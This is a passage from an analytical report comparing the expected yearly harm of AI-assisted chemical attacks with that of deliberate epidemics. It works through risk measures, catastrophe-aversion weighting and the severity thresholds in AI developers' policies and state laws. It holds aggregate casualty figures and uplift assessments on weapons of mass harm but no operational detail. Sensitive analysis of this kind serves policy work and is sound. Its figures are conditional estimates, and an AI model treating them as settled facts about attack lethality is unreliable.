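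### Adding injuries and economic damage

Chemical attacks injure far more people than they kill, so a scale that counts only deaths may understate their harm. In the record that Tin and colleagues compiled, chemical attacks caused 14.5 injuries for every death. The next table applies the two weights used earlier for the record of past attacks.

| | Deaths only | 100 injuries = 1 death | 10 injuries = 1 death |
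|---|---|---|---|
| Biological record | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Chemical record | 19 | 22 | 46 |
| Chemical attacks, all three factors doubled | 152 | 174 | 372 |
| Strongest chemical case | 450 | 515 | 1,100 |

The last two rows assume that injuries rise in proportion to deaths. With the more generous weight, the strongest chemical case exceeds the low end of the reviewers' range for epidemics with AI coaching, but is only about a seventh of their median.

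Counting injuries does not bring the chemical record up to the baseline forecast of 2,000 deaths a year either. Each injury would have to count as more than seven deaths for the two to be equal. If 10 injuries count as one death, the chemical total is 46, or 35 without the injuries from the Tokyo subway attack.

The epidemic figures exclude injuries, although an epidemic would leave many survivors seriously ill. If an epidemic caused 14.5 serious illnesses for each death, counting nonfatal harm would raise both totals in the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. Counting nonfatal harm raises the expected harm of chemical attacks relative to that of epidemics only to the extent that chemical attacks injure more people per death.

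Economic damage raises the same problem. Righetti estimates that a typical pandemic costs the economy about $570,000 per death, which adds less than 7% to the $8.75 million at which he values a life. Chemical attacks may well cost more per death, since even a small one can close a transport system. But they would have to do more than $18 billion of economic damage every year to match the baseline epidemic risk in money.

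### Where the two sides do not match

The 19 chemical deaths a year are a count from past attacks, while the 2,000 epidemic deaths are a forecast. A count can miss attacks or include deaths from other causes, but the death tolls in the studies of chemical attacks differ by a factor of about four at most. The baseline epidemic forecast has a range of 146 to 35,000, a factor of 240. If Aydin's death toll is right instead of Tin and colleagues', the baseline forecast is still more than 20 times the recorded chemical figure.

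The two figures also cover different attackers. The chemical count includes large terrorist organisations, while Righetti's model covers only groups of up to five people, which excludes Aum Shinrikyo. A forecast for all terrorists would be higher, but it is hard to know by how much, because larger organisations have more money and staff but are also easier for the police to detect.

Neither side of the comparison includes very large biological attacks with non-contagious agents. Righetti cites a 1993 US Office of Technology Assessment study, which estimated that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. He leaves out such an attack because he thinks only a group with considerable resources could carry it out. If it killed 130,000 people, a yearly probability of about 1 in 7,000 would match the chemical record in expected deaths. Righetti's total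 also excludes chemical weapons, which he names as a further danger from AI.

The estimates that include AI also differ in quality. Righetti built his from surveys, interviews and past cases, and 11 people reviewed it. The chemical estimate simply doubles three numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to chemical evaluations than to biological ones, and the main gap in the evidence for both is in turning a model's abilities into an estimate of risk. The tests usually cover one AI tool at a time, but an attacker might combine several, so it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the danger.

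Both estimates with AI are conditional. Righetti's 14,000 applies if AI passes his two thresholds and nobody adds safeguards, and the 152 applies if AI doubles all three chemical factors. To get expected harm, an analyst has to weight each estimate by the chance that its condition holds. For example, if there is a one in five chance of AI coaching as Righetti defines it, the approximate means give an expected harm from epidemics of a fifth of 60,000 plus four fifths of 8,000, or about 18,000 deaths a year. The same weighting for chemical attacks gives 46 deaths a year.

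### Three errors to check for

Comparing a median with a mean is the easiest mistake to make, because authors often call both "expected" harm. If Righetti's simulated results follow a log-normal distribution, about 80% of them are below the mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains a similar case, in which human experts' estimates for a ransomware scenario were so skewed that the mean was above the middle half of the distribution. An analyst who has only a median and a range can still roughly estimate the mean, and should do so before dividing one risk by another.

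Another error is to leave out events that have never happened. This puts biological attacks at 0.2 deaths a year and excludes any chemical attack worse than those on record. Both estimates should include unprecedented events on the same basis. If a type of event hasn't happened in 49 years, the upper limit on its yearly chance is about 6%. For chemical attacks that kill 3,000 people, that means up to 180 deaths a year on top of the recorded 19. For epidemics that kill 2.5 million, it means up to 150,000. Both figures are probably far too high, but they show that unprecedented events add much more to the biological estimate.

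The last error is to use a worst case for one side only. Comparing the strongest chemical case, 450 deaths a year, with the baseline epidemic figure of 2,000 makes the gap look like a factor of four. But the chemical figure is based on powerful AI and a massacre every decade, while the epidemic figure is based on neither AI nor bad luck. A comparably pessimistic epidemic figure is 50,000 deaths a year, from Righetti's scenario in which AI also helps with virus discovery. That is more than 100 times the chemical figure. People make the same mistake in the other direction when they compare an epidemic that kills 100 million with an average chemical attack, which kills fewer than three.

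## Choosing between average harm and worst-case harm

Under most assumptions, epidemics have much higher expected harm than chemical attacks. But expected harm is an average over possible years, and banks, insurers and engineers also use other single-number measures of risk. Some of these reverse the ranking.

In a simple reference case, 7.1 chemical attacks happen in an average year and each kills 2.65 people, which reproduces the recorded toll of about 19 deaths a year. There is also a 1.05% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, as in Righetti's scenario with AI coaching. The comparison is uneven because only the epidemic side includes help from AI. It also treats the epidemic's probability and death toll as known, though neither is.

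### Five measures of yearly harm

The median year is the one in the middle when we sort all possible years by death toll. If chemical attacks happen independently of one another, the median year has seven of them and about 19 deaths. It has no epidemic, because 98.95% of years have none.

Expected harm is the mean number of deaths a year, which is 7.1 × 2.65, or about 19, for chemical attacks and 0.0105 × 2,500,000, or 26,250, for epidemics. According to the TU Delft textbook chapter, such a value doesn't show how large the probability or the consequences are. In this case, any given year would have either no epidemic deaths or 2.5 million, not 26,250.

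A third measure is the exceedance probability, P(X ≥ x), the chance that the year's toll X is at least x. It is the height of the risk curve at x. Chemical attacks have a 92% chance of killing at least 10 people in a year, and epidemics have a 1.05% chance. The two curves cross at about 40 deaths, and above that epidemics are more likely than chemical attacks to reach any given toll.

Banks often limit their trading losses using value at risk, the loss that they will stay within with a chosen probability q:

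VaR(q) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ q

With q at 95%, the value at risk is 32 deaths for chemical attacks and zero for epidemics, because the measure leaves out the worst 5% of years and an epidemic has only a 1.05% chance of happening in a given year.

Expected shortfall is the average toll in exactly those years. At 95%, it covers the worst five years in every hundred. On average, 1.05 of those five have an epidemic and 3.95 do not:

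ES(95%) = (1.05 × 2,500,000 + 3.95 × 0) ÷ 5 = 525,000

For chemical attacks, the expected shortfall is about 35 deaths.

| Measure | Chemical attacks | Epidemics | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the median year | 19 | 0 | Chemical |
| Mean deaths per year | 19 | 26,250 | Epidemic |
| Chance of 10 or more deaths | 92% | 1.05% | Chemical |
| Chance of 1,000 or more deaths | almost 0 | 1.05% | Epidemic |
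| 95% value at risk | 32 | 0 | Chemical |
| 99% value at risk | 37 | 2,500,000 | Epidemic |
| 95% expected shortfall | 35 | 525,000 | Epidemic |

Value at risk is an especially poor guide here. For epidemics, it jumps from zero deaths at the 95% level to 2.5 million at the 99% level because the estimated probability, 1.05%, is just above 1%. If the true probability were 0.95%, the 99% value at risk would also be zero. Righetti's 90% range for this probability is 0.15% to 13%, so the 99% value at risk could be either zero or 2.5 million. Expected shortfall changes more gradually across that range, from 75,000 deaths at the bottom to 2.5 million at the top.

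The risk from epidemics is about 1,400 times the risk from chemical attacks by the mean, and 15,000 times by expected shortfall, which averages only the worst 5% of years. All of the harm from epidemics falls in those years, so averaging over them alone multiplies it by 20. Chemical deaths are spread much more evenly, so doing the same less than doubles them.

Real chemical attacks vary far more than those in the reference case. Most kill nobody, so the true median year has fewer than 19 deaths, and a few are much worse than average. Adding one attack every 49 years that kills 200 people, like the Ugandan case in the record, would raise the expected shortfall for chemical attacks to about 100 deaths. That is still about 5,000 times smaller than the figure for epidemics.

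The measures that rank chemical attacks above biological ones have legitimate uses. A hospital deciding how much antidote to stock for an ordinary bad year could sensibly plan for the 95% value at risk. But an AI company that used the same measure to decide which questions to block would give no weight to an epidemic with a 1.05% yearly chance.

### Weighting events by their size

Instead of choosing a particular slice of years, an analyst can count every event and adjust how much its size matters. The usual method is to raise the number of deaths to a power k:

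Weighted harm = f₁d₁ᵏ + f₂d₂ᵏ + … + fₙdₙᵏ

Each f is the frequency of one type of event, and each d is the number of people an event of that type kills. The result is expected deaths when k is 1 and the number of events when k is 0.

| k | Chemical attacks | Epidemics | Epidemics ÷ chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |
| 0.84 | 16 | 2,500 | 150 |
| 1 | 19 | 26,250 | 1,400 |
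| 1.2 | 23 | 500,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 66 billion | 1.3 billion |

The two risks are equal when k is about 0.47. At k = 0.5 they are so close that their order depends on other assumptions. If AI doubled the number of chemical attacks, their success rate and the deaths per success, the chemical figure at k = 0.5 would be 46 instead of 12, and chemical attacks would rank first. At k = 1, with the same doubling, the figure for epidemics would still be about 170 times the chemical figure.

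The choice of k is a judgement about how much each life counts. An event that kills d people gets the same weight as dᵏ separate deaths, so each life lost in it counts dᵏ⁻¹ times as much as the life of someone who dies alone. A life counts the same regardless of how many others are lost with it only when k is 1. If k is 0.5, an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is only as bad as 1,581 separate deaths, and each victim counts less than a thousandth as much as someone who dies alone. If k is 1.2, each victim counts 19 times as much. If k is 2, the epidemic is as bad as 6.25 trillion separate deaths, which is several hundred times the number of people alive.

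Unless k is 1, the result also depends on what counts as one event. Attackers often carry out a series of attacks, which an analyst could record as several events or as one. If we treat all of a year's chemical attacks as a single event, their weighted harm at k = 0.5 falls from 12 to about 4, although the number of deaths is the same.

### What catastrophe aversion means

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, use "catastrophe aversion" to mean preferring, of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. In the formula above, this means a k greater than 1. They call the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance, and indifference between the two risks catastrophe neutrality.

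One example is the rule that the US president and vice president do not fly together. If each flight has a probability p of crashing, the expected number of deaths is 2p whether they share a plane or not. Flying separately reduces the probability of losing both leaders from p to p², but makes it almost twice as likely that at least one of them dies. The rule makes sense if losing both is more than twice as bad as losing one.

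A family may prefer the reverse. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined four relatives who must fly, knowing that one of the four available planes is defective but not which one. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they split up, but if they fly together, almost certainly none of them will be left to mourn the others. Whether several deaths at once are worse than the same number of separate deaths therefore depends on what the survivors lose.

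### Reasons to give catastrophes extra weight

Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to probability times consequence. They thought that even a risk curve was not enough, because uncertainty about the curve requires a family of curves. For epidemics, one curve might assume a yearly probability of 0.15% and another 13%. They also extended the curve to a surface for cases with two kinds of damage, which would let an analyst measure deaths and injuries separately instead of deciding how many injuries equal one death.

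This is a strong argument for showing decision makers more than the mean. But it does not imply that catastrophes should get extra weight, because someone could look at the whole family of curves and still count every life equally.

The prospect of social collapse is a more direct reason. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three problems. One has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would deal with the first problem before the others, because losing about two thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Food supplies, hospitals and government could fail, and the survivors would suffer too.

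That is a good reason to count all the consequences of a very large epidemic, but expected harm can already account for much of this. If an epidemic that kills 100 million people also causes a famine that kills 50 million, the analyst should enter a toll of 150 million in the sum. Raising k as well could count the famine twice. The argument also applies mainly to the largest epidemics. COVID-19 killed millions of people without causing societies to collapse, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million would probably not cause collapse either.

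Irreversibility is a related concern, because governments can learn from a small attack and improve their defences, but a civilisation that does not recover cannot. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Richard Posner estimated the value of preventing human extinction. He assumed a future population of 12 billion and valued each life at $28 million, several times the usual figure, to reflect the horror of the event, which gave a total of $336 quadrillion. Rheinberger and Treich note that others consider even this much too low. One reason to think so is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Counting those lives can give a far larger total with k still at 1, since the additional weight comes from including more people.

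### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known mathematical argument that catastrophes can dominate a decision. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that the amount a society should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future can be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

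The proof combines two ideas. The first is that people value extra consumption more when they have less. In a standard model, the value of one more unit is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a fraction of today's level and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a society whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level values an extra unit 10,000 times as much as we do.

The other idea is that people must use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve whose width is unknown. A forecaster has to allow for the curve being wider than it looks, and averaging over all possible widths produces a distribution with fatter tails than any bell curve. As disasters in these tails get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of extra consumption rises, so the product of the two keeps growing and its sum has no limit. More data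 helps, but no finite amount removes the problem.

Weitzman made the sum finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some minimum. He derived the minimum from the value a society places on its own survival, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at the minimum is worth 10,000 times as much as today. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%, and an extra unit is worth a million times as much. The sum therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody knows. Cutting off the tail has the same drawback, because the result depends on where the analyst cuts. Weitzman thought that only strong prior knowledge of a limit on total damage could solve the problem.

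His fellow economist William Nordhaus responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem needs special conditions, which do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) explains the problem using building rules near an earthquake fault. A planner might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance each year and then consider rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance from the fault barely changes, the tail is irrelevant. If it changes a lot but settles down, there is "weak tail dominance". If it keeps growing, there is "strong tail dominance", which is the case the dismal theorem describes, and no best policy exists.

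Fat tails alone do not cause strong dominance. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the sum is infinite only if η is at least 1 plus the tail exponent, which is lower for fatter tails. He estimated the exponent from the largest falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were around 4, and the lowest was above 2.3. Weitzman's η of 2 would therefore be too low to make the sum infinite. A weakness of this evidence is that national economic records since 1950 contain no global catastrophe, just as the terrorism databases contain no deliberate epidemic.

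Nordhaus also objected to what the model implies about spending. If the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, a society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10 to the power of a million. But societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinous. He added that a fat tail may not affect policy if no available policy can prevent the worst outcomes.

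Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a case of strong tail dominance, but that tail events can still be extremely important. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular model.

Epidemics fit Nordhaus's middle category. The world's population limits how many people they can kill, so the dismal theorem does not apply, but their average death toll still depends on that limit. With Cirillo and Taleb's tail, lowering the limit from 7.7 billion deaths to 770 million would reduce the average from 7 million deaths per epidemic to roughly 3 million, but would not change the ranking.

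A higher k makes the limit matter much more. With the same tail, each tenfold increase in the size of an epidemic contributes about 2.4 times as much to expected deaths as the previous one. If k is 2, each increase contributes 24 times as much to the weighted harm as the previous one, so nearly all of that harm comes from epidemics that come close to killing everyone. If k is 0.5, each increase contributes about a quarter less than the previous one, and the largest epidemics no longer dominate. A decision made with a k of 2 is therefore based almost entirely on the events we know least about.

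### Reasons not to add weight

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that there is not enough justification for modelling an accident's impact on society with the power formula or any other function of the number of deaths. One of their reasons is that accidents signal future trouble. By this reasoning, a chemical attack that killed five people with a substance designed by AI might matter more than a conventional attack that killed 50, because it would show that a new method works. No value of k can express that, but an analyst could partly account for it by raising the estimated frequency of later attacks.

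Their criticism also applies when k is 1, if the aim is to predict how society will react. It is less of a problem if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, since the number of deaths is then what matters.

#### What the public prefers

If most people wanted governments to prioritize catastrophes, officials would have a democratic reason to do so. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the evidence and found more against catastrophe aversion than for it. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion and three are mixed.

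In a study of London's Underground, researchers asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate ones were. Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather make accidents that kill one person less frequent or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the small accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have saved more lives on average.

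People's choices depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average. When the description gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. When it gave the number of deaths, 22% did. In a later version that gave both, 43% did.

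Some of the studies may have measured a sense of fairness instead. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving the whole supply to half of them would leave that half with a 5% chance and the rest with 15%. All but one participant chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the difference in spread is tiny, and the participants' answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

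Fairness and catastrophe avoidance can also conflict in principle. Suppose that under one arrangement, a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, and under another, it decides which one of them dies. The expected toll is one death in both cases. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the second arrangement because it rules out two deaths, but that arrangement guarantees that one person survives only because the other dies.

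These studies are a weak guide to deliberate epidemics. All the choices about deaths were hypothetical, and most scenarios involved fewer than 1,000 people. Attitudes also vary with the type of danger. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in a study of nuclear accidents, which people dread and cannot control, while Rheinberger found acceptance for road accidents. A deliberate epidemic is probably more like the nuclear case. Low concern about very large tolls may also reflect a limit of human feeling more than a considered judgement. Psychologists call this limit "psychophysical numbing", in which each additional death affects people less as the total grows.

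Even if officials accepted the public's answers as given, epidemics would still rank first. Rheinberger's study of road accidents gave a k of 0.84, and at that value epidemics in the reference case are about 150 times as harmful as chemical attacks. For chemical attacks to rank first, the public would have to discount large tolls much more steeply.

#### Inconsistent decisions

Several European countries regulate dangerous facilities using a chart called an FN-curve, which shows how often accidents kill at least n people. The regulator draws a limit on the chart, and a facility fails if its curve rises above the limit at any point. A limit that falls in proportion to 1/n requires accidents with ten times the deaths to be ten times as rare. A steeper limit requires them to be even rarer and is called catastrophe averse.

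Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such limits can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two facilities. One has an accident that kills 10 people about once every 10 years, and the other has one that kills 100 about once a century. If the regulator lets each facility have accidents that kill n or more people at most 1/n times a year, both are exactly at their limit.

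If the regulator assesses the two facilities together, the limit doubles to 2/n. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill at least 10 people, against a limit of 0.2, and 0.01 a year that kill at least 100, against a limit of 0.02. The pair reaches only 55% of the limit, so it appears to have plenty of room for extra danger, although neither facility has changed. This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the limit, and that point is different for the two facilities. Expected deaths do not have this problem, because each facility causes one a year and together they cause two.

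Value at risk can be inconsistent in the opposite direction. For example, five independent threats might each have a 1.05% yearly chance of killing 2.5 million people. An official who assessed each threat separately would find a 95% value at risk of zero every time. But together the threats have a 5.1% chance of causing at least one such disaster in a year, so their combined value at risk is at least 2.5 million deaths.

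Evans and Verlander recommended minimising expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents after the analyst has decided how bad each size of accident is. The power formula is one way to set those values, and it allows k to be above 1, which gives large accidents more than proportional weight. Their objection therefore rules out deciding by a single point on a curve, but does not show that catastrophe aversion is irrational.

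#### Tiny probabilities

As k rises, the ranking depends more on probabilities that nobody can estimate. The table shows the annual probability that an epidemic killing 2.5 million people would need to have to match the chemical record.

| k | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 140 |
| 0.84 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 2 million |
| 2 | 1 in 125 billion |

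If k is 2, a sceptic would have to be confident that such an epidemic happens less than once in 125 billion years, about nine times the age of the universe. No evidence about terrorists or viruses could justify that confidence, so epidemics would always rank first, as would almost any other imagined catastrophe of that size. Analysts would no longer need to study the probabilities, which is a good reason to distrust the measure.

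Extreme weights would also make it hard to consider anything else. Walsh argues that risk managers should compare any increase in risk from a technology with its benefits, and should consider ethical and social norms. If one epidemic counts as trillions of deaths, even a tiny increase in its probability outweighs every medical benefit an AI system could offer.

But tiny probabilities do not justify ignoring the tail either. Righetti's estimates range from about 1 in 700 to 1 in 100 a year, probabilities that insurers and safety engineers routinely deal with. The objection is much stronger against a k of 2, or against human extinction scenarios, than against including his epidemics in a calculation of expected harm.

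### When expected harm favours chemical attacks

Expected harm already includes the tail of rare but very severe attacks, so someone who uses it can rank chemical attacks above biological ones only by assuming that the tail is thin, capping it, or rejecting it as not credible.

If the tail were thin, even successful releases would kill few people. At a yearly probability of 1.05%, they would have to kill fewer than about 1,800 people on average for expected deaths to fall below the chemical record. That is far below the 10,000 deaths at which Righetti's epidemics start. Capping the deaths counted per event would have the same effect only if the cap were also below about 1,800, or below about 14,500 if AI doubled all three chemical factors.

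Dismissing the tail risk as too unlikely means believing its yearly probability is below about 1 in 130,000. Unlike a cap, this is a belief about the world, which evidence could change.

So even people who are not catastrophe averse have reason to put epidemics first when comparing total harm. Attitudes to catastrophe matter more when the expected harms are close. If the 2026 laboratory trial's central estimate of uplift is right, the expected harm AI adds to epidemics is close to what it adds in the strongest chemical case.

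| k | Added chemical harm, strongest case | Added epidemic harm, from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 170 | 34 |
| 1 | 430 | 360 |
| 1.2 | 1,700 | 6,900 |

Using the value of k from the road accident study, chemical attacks are five times as harmful as epidemics, but with mild catastrophe aversion, epidemics are four times as harmful as chemical attacks. Two officials who agree on all the facts could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to restrict AI help with chemical or biological attacks first.

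## Setting severity thresholds and precautions

AI companies and legislators have had to decide which attacks to guard against without waiting for better estimates. Many of them use a severity threshold, the minimum harm an event must cause to count as catastrophic. Where they set the threshold largely determines whether chemical attacks count.

### Why Anthropic puts pandemics first

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers individuals and small groups who might use AI to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. Within that category, Anthropic prioritises biological threats with pandemic potential "for the time being". It reasons that the consequences of a biological attack are large enough to make the expected harm substantial even if few people attempt one. In an earlier post, Anthropic had cited the potential consequences as its reason for starting with biological weapons,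 and the report adds the rate of attempts to that argument.

Anthropic also thinks AI could be responsible for more of the damage from biological attacks, because it could remove the shortages of knowledge and skill that hold attackers back. It cites Righetti's study as preliminary evidence that AI could raise the likelihood of an attack, but stresses how uncertain the study's methods are. It adds that defences against these weapons are hard to build and that an attack may come without early warning.

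Chemical attacks rank lower because Anthropic believes they would probably reach catastrophic levels only through many smaller attacks, which would give someone a chance to detect them before the total harm became catastrophic. Anthropic plans to keep examining chemical threats.

Anthropic uses different measures in these arguments. For biology, it multiplies severity by probability. For chemicals, it asks whether the total could pass a threshold, and it doesn't count deaths below that threshold. Most estimates of expected harm would still put biology first, but they would also count chemical attacks, at somewhere between 19 and a few hundred deaths a year. A developer could compare that toll with the cost of preventing the attacks.

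### How far detection helps

A simple model can test the detection argument. Suppose one group carries out repeated attacks, each killing the same number of people, and the police have a fixed chance of catching the group after each one. The table shows the chance that the group kills 3,000 people before being caught.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed | 1% chance of capture each time | 10% chance | 30% chance |
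|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 0.2% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 60 | 55% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 500 | 6 | 95% | 59% | 17% |

Anthropic's argument holds for attacks of the usual size. Even a very weak police force would almost certainly stop a group that kills five people at a time before it killed 3,000. The argument is much weaker if each attack kills hundreds, because the police then have only a few chances to stop the group. It therefore assumes that AI will not make single chemical attacks much deadlier, and this is the part of the chemical estimate with the least evidence.

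Authorities have caught attackers less reliably than a fixed chance of capture suggests. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in 1994, and the police did not stop it from attacking the Tokyo subway less than a year later. Governments knew that Islamic State was carrying out chemical attacks, but they could not simply arrest a group that held territory.

Detection prevents far fewer deaths when attackers act separately than when one group plans all the attacks. If 100 unconnected people each carry out one attack that kills five, 500 people die, even if the police catch every attacker the next day. A single group that planned the same 100 attacks, with a 10% chance of capture after each, would carry out about 10 and kill about 50 people.

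Early attacks could still help prevent later ones by other people. Suppose each attack led shops, police and AI companies to take precautions that cut the chance of every later attack by 2%. About 55 of the 100 attacks would then happen, killing about 275 people, which is a large improvement but still more than five times the toll from the single group.

Expected harm includes the deaths that occur before anyone detects a pattern, even if the total, say fifty, is far below a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense. The detection argument is good evidence that small chemical attacks are unlikely to add up to thousands of deaths, but it does not show that their yearly toll would be low.

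### What CB-1 and CB-2 cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes two capability thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but the policy sets no minimum number of deaths. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, not as defined in law, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

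The CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would let this team design and deploy a new agent without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic measures the model's contribution against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must also be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

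This wording dates from May, when Anthropic revised the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). In April, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond COVID-19. The current version therefore requires more of the model, but it also covers less destructive weapons.

In April, Anthropic had explained that many models already gave significant help if the old wording was read literally, because they made any team more productive. The company wanted a threshold for a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert. By August, it judged that its models might give significant uplift to such teams but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The revision is defensible, but under the old wording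 the same judgement could have meant that the models had met the threshold.

Both thresholds include chemical weapons by name, but a chemical weapon could hardly meet the severity condition for CB-2. Anthropic cites estimates of 7 million to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19. It would take more than 2,300 chemical attacks, each killing 3,000 people, to reach the lower figure. CB-2 is in effect a biological threshold, unless Anthropic gives heavy weight to economic disruption.

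In its expert tests of Claude Mythos Preview that April, Anthropic set different severity thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Biology experts explored events with a significantly greater impact than COVID-19, while chemistry experts explored events worse than the worst known terrorist attacks, which Anthropic put at more than 3,000 casualties. "Casualties" here probably means deaths alone, because the Tokyo attack injured about 5,500 people and would otherwise have exceeded a threshold meant to be higher than any past attack.

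A separate chemical threshold makes sense, because one that required millions of deaths would exclude almost any chemical scenario. But Anthropic's scoring rule makes the chemical threshold less useful. Experts graded the model's help from 0 to 4, and Anthropic would treat the result as a sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of them, and no fewer than three, gave it a 4. Only two chemical experts took part, so they could not have triggered the rule on their own even if both had given a 4. No expert did, and the median grade was 2.

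### Thresholds in other frameworks and in law

Other texts use much lower or more precise thresholds. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In its August 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, focuses on risks of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

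California is one of two American states that have put severity thresholds into law. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon. Large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

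New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Legislators later replaced that threshold with California's definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment also specified harm from a single incident. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

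Anthropic has another definition for complying with such rules. It covers large-scale harm, "including but not limited to" more than 50 deaths from a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage.

| Definition | People harmed | Do serious injuries count? | Must it be a single incident? | Alternative: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands | Yes | No | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
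| xAI | More than 100 | No | No | Over $1 billion |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Over $1 billion |
| New York, original RAISE Act | At least 100 | Yes | No | At least $1 billion |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | Over $1 billion |
| Anthropic, for compliance | More than 50 | Not in its example | Yes | $1 billion |

The word "catastrophic" can refer to 51 serious injuries, but researchers sometimes reserve it for far larger events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes and gave more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses as examples. No recorded chemical attack comes near that death toll, and neither does the Bhopal disaster.

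None of the thresholds in the table includes a numerical probability. California's "foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should state the maximum risk it will accept as both a probability and a severity, as other high-risk industries do. All 12 companies whose frameworks they examined scored below 25% on this point. Without a probability, a severity threshold shows which events a company wants to prevent but not how hard it will try.

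### Tokyo and 100 small attacks

The 1995 Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured about 5,500. Suppose a similar attack happened today and the attackers had received expert-level help from an AI model.

To meet California's threshold, the attack would need at least 38 serious injuries in addition to the 13 deaths. That is 0.7% of the injured, so the attack would almost certainly qualify. New York's original threshold would have required 87 serious injuries, or 1.6%. If "thousands" in OpenAI's threshold means at least 2,000, more than a third of the injuries would have to be grave, which is unlikely because many people had only mild symptoms. xAI's threshold and the example in Anthropic's compliance definition count only deaths, and 13 is too few for either.

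Suppose that AI helps with 100 separate attacks that each kill five people. The total is 500 deaths, about 38 times as many as in the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack.

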